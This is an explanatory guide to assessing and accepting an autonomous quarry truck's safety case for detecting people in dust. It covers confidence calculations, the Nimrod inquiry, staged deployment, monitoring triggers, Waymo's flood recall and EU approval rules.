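A director might reasonably want the assessor to say "I am 90% confident that the truck is safe in dust". Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate such a figure, including Bayesian methods and belief functions. Belief functions keep a lack of evidence separate from evidence against a claim.

The best case for numbers is that they show which doubt matters most. Suppose the trials support a miss rate of 2% in light dust, but the assessor sees a 5% chance that they were so unrepresentative that they prove nothing. If the truck would miss everyone in that case, the expected miss rate is:

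0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 100% = 6.9%

Even if the trials had supported a miss rate of zero, the result would still be 5%. More trials of the same kind would achieve little, so the company should spend its money checking whether the trials resemble real work.

The method's weakness is that the 5% is a judgement, which the calculation can't test. An assessor who chose 1% would get a miss rate of about 3%, and one who chose 10% would get about 12%.

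Confidence that several claims are all true can be lower than confidence in each one. If the assessor is 95% confident in each of the six claims about dust and they are independent, the confidence that all are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. Depending on how the doubts are related, it could be anywhere from 70% to 95%. A director who sees only the combined figure also can't tell whether six claims are slightly doubtful or one is very weak.

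Another method measures the share of recorded doubts that the supplier has resolved. A supplier that has resolved 8 of 10 can raise its score from 80% to 90% by adding ten trivial doubts and resolving them all, without making the truck any safer.

Bloomfield and colleagues call calculating confidence a research topic and expect that many situations will need a judgement in words instead. A scale by the economist Sheila Dow, which Burton uses, explains why. Uncertainty from chance and from the limited number of trials can be expressed in figures. It is harder to put a figure on whether the relevant evidence is complete, and there is no reliable figure for whether anyone understands what makes the truck miss people. The company should demand numbers for test results and use rough calculations to compare doubts, but it should not accept a truck on the basis of an overall score above 90%.

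### The Nimrod criticism

A supplier writes a safety case to show that its product is safe, so the supplier tends to look for supporting evidence. The best-known warning about this is the loss of Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the design flaws behind the fire.

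Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for some 30 years, and the safety case became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems, which drew it up, left roughly 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. An independent adviser, QinetiQ, endorsed the work without checking it properly. Haddon-Cave proposed the name "risk case" to remind authors to look for risks.

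A truck supplier can make the same mistake by writing that its trucks have worked 200,000 hours without hitting anyone. That record means little unless the supplier knows how often someone stood in front of a truck in dust.

Independent assessment is the usual reply to this criticism, but it helps only if the assessor has the time, skill and access to examine the original records. Having an independent adviser was not enough for the Nimrod. To check whether its assessor has read the test logs, the company can ask which claim came closest to failing and why.

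Bloomfield and colleagues also recommend deliberately searching for "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might not hold. Some contradict the claim, such as a video of the truck driving past a dummy. Others undermine the link between the evidence and the claim, such as finding that the dummy was warmer than a person and so easier for a thermal camera to detect. One technique is to have someone write the most convincing case they can that the truck is dangerous in dust.

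Defeaters are also part of Assurance 2.0, a newer form of the claims, arguments and evidence approach. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, applies Assurance 2.0 to cars.

The search for doubts can also become a formality if the supplier lists only those it can easily answer. The company should therefore collect doubts from people who gain nothing from the sale, such as fitters and water cart drivers. It should also agree in writing, before each test, what result would show that the claim is false. A claim such as "The truck performs robustly in dust" is too vague for any result to disprove, whereas a single miss would disprove "The truck misses none of 149 dummies".

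### Questions for a non-specialist

A project manager who can't assess a neural network can still put these questions to the supplier and the assessor.

| Question | Strong evidence | Warning sign | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could a test show that the claim is false? | A miss rate for named conditions | "Robust performance in dust" | The supplier rewrites the claim |
| Is this the truck we are buying? | The versions and settings in the test log match those on the truck | "An equivalent version" | Repeat the tests, or show that the change can't affect detection |
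| Did the tests take place in our conditions? | Separate results for each situation on our road | One overall figure | Restrict the truck to tested situations |
| What happens at the edge of the limits? | Timed tests of entering and leaving dust | "Not intended for heavy dust" | Agree a limit that someone can measure, and test it |
| Does safety depend on someone's actions? | Records show that people act in time | A written procedure but no records | Observe the work for a month, or automate it |
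| Who tried to prove the claim wrong? | A list of failures found, and what followed from each | Nobody found any | Pay for more days of trying to make the truck fail |
| What do we still not know? | A register with actions and names | An empty register, or many entries "under review" | No acceptance until every entry has an action |
| What if one report is wrong? | A fence or a low speed also protects people | Everything depends on one test | Add separate protection |

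The answers lead to one of four outcomes. The company can accept the truck if the evidence supports every claim and the remaining gaps are small. It can accept the truck with restrictions if the evidence is good for only some situations and the site can reliably keep the truck out of the others. It needs more evidence if a claim may be true but no practical restriction would avoid the doubtful situation. It should reject the truck if the evidence shows that the truck fails to detect too many people and neither a repair nor a restriction would leave a useful machine.

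### The quarry's decision

This invented file contains the evidence about dust for the truck on offer.

| Evidence | Result | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Version records | Software 4.2 and the same settings in the trial and on delivery | Fits |
| Light dust by day | No misses in 149 trials | Meets the 2% limit |
| Light dust at night | No misses in 31 trials, but the plan required 59 | Does not yet show 5% |
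| Thick dust by day, at 15 km/h | No misses in 99 trials | Meets the 3% limit |
| Sudden dust clouds | 1 of 236 missed, and 41 needless stops in 500 hours | Meets both limits |
| Shift supervisors' logs | Trucks slowed up to 12 minutes late on 2 of 30 dusty days | Too unreliable |
| Sensor cleaning | Detection range falls from 38 to 33 metres during a dusty shift | Sufficient, as the truck needs 21 |
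| Assessor's attempts to make the truck fail | 3 misses in 12 runs on the eastern bend, in light dust with a low sun | Evidence against the claim |

The night trials stopped early because the autumn was wet. With 31 trials and no misses, the true miss rate could still be about 9%, so the company can't assume it is below 5%.

The result from the eastern bend is harder to judge. Suppose only 1% of encounters in light dust happen there with a low sun. A miss rate of 25% in those encounters adds 0.25 percentage points to the overall rate, so the truck may still meet the 2% limit. But the company now knows where and when the truck is more likely to fail to detect someone, and it can avoid the danger cheaply. If a surveyor were injured there, the company would find it hard to justify to them why it relied on the average.

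The late responses in the logs came from the quarry's staff, so better software in the truck would not correct them. On those two days, the trucks drove at full speed in dust, although the company had tested them in such dust only at 15 km/h.

The company accepts the truck with restrictions:

- Visibility meters along the road slow the trucks automatically below 40 metres and stop them below 15. The company tests this before the first shift.
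- At night, the meters stop the trucks whenever visibility falls below 100 metres. Once the remaining 28 trials in light dust are complete without a miss, the limit drops to 40 metres.
- In dusty weather, the trucks stay off the eastern bend for the first hour after sunrise and the last hour before sunset, until the supplier has corrected the fault and the company has repeated the trial.

A few changes to the file would lead to a different decision. If all 59 night trials were complete, the logs were reliable and the truck had missed nothing on the bend, the company could accept it within its normal operating limits. If a technician had updated the lidar's software halfway through the trial, the earlier results would apply only to the old software, and the company would need more evidence. If the truck had missed 30 of the 149 dummies in light dust by day, at a quarry that is dusty for half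 the year, and no repair was expected, the company should reject it.

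## What must be checked after acceptance?

The company based its decision on tests of one software version, on the haul road as it was during the trial. After acceptance, grit scratches the lidar's window and vibration loosens its mount. The working face moves, so the road gets longer and the dust may come from a different kind of stone. A trial in a wet autumn provides little evidence about a dry July. The map goes out of date as soon as someone moves a footpath. The supplier also sends software updates.

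People's behaviour can also change, which can raise the risk even if the truck stays the same. A fitter who has seen the truck stop for him fifty times may start to step out in front of it. The acceptance plan assumed that someone would be in a truck's path in light dust by day 6 times in 100 years. If this rose to 30 times, a truck exactly at its limits would cause about one collision every 840 years, which would miss the company's target of no more than one every 1,000 years.

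The company can't buy a ready-made method for tracking all this. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a European research project that is developing one for road vehicles. It calls safety assessment during use "conceptual, not yet operational" and notes that periodic vehicle inspections were not designed for such complex systems.

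### What to measure while the truck works

Accidents are too rare to measure, so the company has to measure more frequent events. The acceptance plan's estimate is that someone will be in a truck's path about 70 times in 100 years, so there is an even chance that a year passes without a case.

One cheap method is to place a crouching dummy in grey overalls beside a fenced part of the road and move it every week. Each passing truck records its position when it first detects the dummy and its estimate of the distance to the dummy. The company can compare both with surveyed distances.

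The triggers in the table are illustrative. "Restrict" means a limit of 15 km/h and no driving in dust. "Withdraw" means parking the truck until someone has found and corrected the cause.

| Measure | Expected | Investigate | Restrict | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of working time in degraded states, per month | 4% | Above 6% | Above 10% | Above 20% |
| Dust episodes without an alarm, in a later review of 50 | 0 or 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
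| Needless stops in 500 hours | 41 | Above 50 or below 20 | Above 100 | Above 200 |
| Shortest distance at which the truck first detects the dummy | 33 metres | Below 30 | Below 25 | Below 15 |
| Distance estimates with errors above the stated 95% limit, out of 100 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| People in a truck's path, per year | 0 or 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Triggers have to allow for chance. If three or more misses in 50 independent episodes trigger an investigation, a dust monitor exactly at its 2% limit would trigger one in about 8% of reviews, so some investigations will find nothing wrong. The same monitor would miss five or more episodes in only 0.3% of reviews. If its miss rate had risen to 10%, 89% of reviews would trigger an investigation.

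The reviewer should use the roadside visibility meters to select the dust episodes, because the truck has no record of an alarm it failed to raise. A supplier's own records can also be incomplete. Tesla, for example, reported data and labelling limits to NHTSA.

A fall in needless stops from 41 to 15 may mean that the system has improved, or only that a technician raised a threshold. More time in degraded states may only mean that a dry summer caused more dust, which the visibility meters would show. If they show no extra dust, the sensors are the more likely cause.

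Software can also give a warning before anyone has checked its outputs. Fraunhofer IESE added defects such as blur and fog to test images, then fitted a curve relating an image batch's distance from the training data to the model's error rate. During operation, the curve predicts the error rate from that distance alone. If the predicted rate rises, the supplier can retrain the model or return to an earlier version. Because the curve is based on artificial defects, the company should compare its predictions with error rates measured on labelled images from the quarry.

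Some events should trigger action the first time they happen. If a truck fails to detect a person in time to stop, the company should immediately park every truck with the same software, even if nobody was hurt.

### Which tests to repeat after a change

The company starts with the safety case and marks every claim in it whose evidence depends on the changed part, or on anything that receives data from that part. It then repeats the tests behind those claims unless the supplier can show that the change can't affect the results. The table applies this to some invented changes.

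| Change | What it could affect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New radio software, with identical detection files | Delay of alerts and stop orders | Timed handovers and remote stops |
| New detection software | Every detection result | All recordings, then the full trial with unseen runs |
| Replacement lidar of the same model | Alignment and range | Detection distances, and positions at surveyed posts |
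| New software inside the lidar | Faint signals from people in dust | Dust monitor tests, and trials with dummies in clear air and dust |
| Different dust alarm threshold | Missed dust and needless stops | Both counts at the new setting |
| New stretch of road on the map | Position, speed limits, radio coverage and stopping places | Comparison with the real road, then dummy trials on the new stretch |

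Replaying recorded sensor data is the cheapest way to check new detection software, because the old and new versions can process the same scenes. Recordings are less useful after a change to the lidar, because the stored scans were made before the change.

In this invented comparison, both versions process 1,000 recorded approaches, many of them chosen because they are difficult.

| Situation | Approaches | Missed by the old version | Missed by the new version |
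|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, day | 600 | 12 | 3 |
| Clear, night | 200 | 4 | 2 |
| Light dust, day | 150 | 3 | 2 |
| Light dust, night | 50 | 1 | 5 |
| **All** | **1,000** | **20** | **12** |

The new version misses 40% fewer people overall but five times as many in light dust at night. The total improves because most of the recordings come from clear days. Suppose the old version missed one person in dust at night, and the new version missed that person and four others. If the versions were equally good in those conditions, there would be a 1 in 16 chance (½⁴) that all four differences went against the new one. The result could still be bad luck, but it justifies staged runs in those conditions before the company installs the update. If the weakness is real, the company can keep the old version or stop using the trucks in dust at night.

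Any running estimate of the miss rate, such as one from CUBICS, also has to start again with new detection software.

### Waymo's flooded road

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had to restrict its service in April 2026 because of a weakness in how its cars handled flooded roads. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit on 20 April. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The flood carried it away, and Waymo temporarily suspended its service in San Antonio, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*.

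The car's sensors had detected the danger but the car responded wrongly, so better detection alone would not have prevented this. The equivalent in a quarry would be a truck that detects thick dust but merely slows down when it should stop.

Waymo responded to this single event the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars from driving where and when flooding on faster roads was more likely. Four days later its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. Waymo owned them all, so it could apply the restriction without waiting for customers to act. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the regulator NHTSA noted that the permanent remedy was still under development and asked for an amended report.

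Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) cites Waymo's own data from 170 million driverless miles, in which its cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. Even if that average is right, it did not reveal this problem because it does not measure how the cars handle floods.

Caution about water can also cause needless stops. FOX 7 Austin reports that a Waymo car blocked traffic in Austin in early May, apparently because of water on the road, while witnesses saw human drivers pass through in the next lane. It is unclear whether the new restrictions contributed, but a company that tightens its limits after an incident should expect more needless stops and count them.

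A purchaser should also check whether a correction covers similar cases. *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* (CBS News) describes cars that drove past ramp-closure signs. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. The November recall may address new failures or further correct the earlier ones. At the quarry, a correction for closed roads should pass tests with cones, barriers and a person waving, no matter which of these the truck originally ignored.

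### Accepting the truck in stages

Staged acceptance limits how many people a hidden fault can endanger before anyone finds it. The company starts with few operating conditions and strong protection, and adds conditions only when it has evidence for them. An illustrative plan for the quarry has five stages.

| Stage | Use | Protection | Evidence needed before it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One truck on clear days | Nobody on foot near the road, and a person in the cab who can stop the truck | The acceptance trial for clear days |
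| 2 | One truck, clear days and nights, normal traffic | A remote supervisor who watches only this truck | 200 hours in stage 1, with an explanation for every stop and intervention |
| 3 | Dust by day | Visibility meters that slow and stop the truck | 500 hours in stage 2 without reaching a restriction trigger, and 60 tests of the meters without a failure |
| 4 | Light dust at night | The same meters | The 28 missing night trials, without a miss |
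| 5 | Eight trucks | Enough supervisors for simultaneous alerts | Timed handovers with all eight trucks on the radio network |

Good results in one stage don't prove that the next is safe. The 500 hours in stage 2 are in clear air, so the company needs the dust trials as well. It can also run the system in shadow mode to collect detections in dust before stage 3. The stage 2 hours can reveal problems that nobody planned for, such as a radio dead spot or a delivery driver who ignores the barriers.

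Stage 5 needs separate evidence even though each truck works well alone, because eight trucks together may overload the radio network or raise enough dust to affect one another.

The company should be as ready to go back a stage as to move forward. If the supplier replaces the detection software during stage 4, the trucks go back to running only on clear days until the new version has passed the repeated trials. A production target that assumes stage 5 by a fixed date would put pressure on whoever reviews the evidence.

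Public authorities also use stages. Germany first approves the vehicle and then separately authorises the area where it may drive, according to Tarantas News' *Germany just gave self-driving cars their first real exam*. The EU has limited driverless vehicles in its special approval scheme to 1,500 registrations per type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) explains that the Commission will lift this limit first for automated parking, which takes place at very low speed, and adds technical requirements for that use.

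### What the EU requires after approval

The main EU rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which governs the approval of driving systems for fully automated road vehicles. It probably doesn't cover a quarry truck, but a purchaser can still use parts of it.

Before approval, a manufacturer must show that its system will not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. It also needs processes to manage safety over the vehicle's lifetime, including when sensors wear or new traffic scenarios appear.

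An authority certifies the manufacturer's safety management for at most three years and may check it at any time. It must withdraw the certificate if it finds major failings that the manufacturer does not address immediately. The vehicle's approval may then end too.

After approval, the manufacturer has three reporting deadlines:

- **Without delay:** collisions while the system is driving that injure someone badly enough to need medical assistance, trigger an airbag or cause damage above a threshold.
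- **Within one month:** problems that the manufacturer has to remedy, such as driving outside the operating limits or failing to reach a safe stop when necessary.
- **Every year:** a wider list that includes maintenance problems, misuse and requests for remote help.

The annual report must show that performance in use is consistent with the assessment made before approval. The quarry needs this comparison of observed and predicted results. Authorities can ask for the supporting data.

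The reporting rules have two weaknesses as a model for the quarry. They set deadlines for reports but no number of events at which a vehicle must slow down or stop operating. The annual figures also give only an overall rate per hour or kilometre for each vehicle type, which could hide a problem that occurs only in fog. The quarry company should ask for the same figures broken down by situation, and agree in advance how many events will require a vehicle to slow down or stop.

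### Is the public part of an experiment?

Magnus Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, criticises this whole approach. He argues that the EU regulation leaves the uncertainties and risks unresolved at approval, and that regulators and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology after vehicles are on the market. In his view, testing and deployment merge, and the public become subjects of a "continuously extended laboratory".

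The case for staged deployment begins with the limits of laboratory tests, which Eriksson accepts can't fully verify how driverless vehicles behave in real conditions. Kalra and Paddock estimate that settling the question with road tests alone would take 275 million miles without a death. If authorities demanded certainty first, no driverless vehicle could enter service, including any that would save lives. Deploying vehicles in stages exposes far fewer people to unknown faults than putting them everywhere at once, while evidence accumulates.

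That answers the objection about the amount of risk better than the one about consent. A passenger chooses to ride in a robotaxi, but a pedestrian who crosses in front of it has not agreed to anything. People outside the authorities also may not get to see the results. *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving*, an opinion piece from the road safety organisation ETSC, complains that European reports on failures of assisted driving systems remain closed to researchers and the public. Those systems still need a driver, but secrecy would be at least as hard to justify for vehicles without one.

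Staged deployment is therefore easier to defend when each stage protects people by means other than the software being tested, and when the people at risk can see the results. A quarry can meet both conditions more easily than a city. The company can fence the footpath, tell fitters and surveyors which stage the trucks have reached, and show them the monthly figures. It can also let anyone on site stop a truck by radio and have the workers' safety representative agree to each new stage. Visiting delivery drivers will know none of this, so someone has to brief them at the gate or keep them off the haul road.
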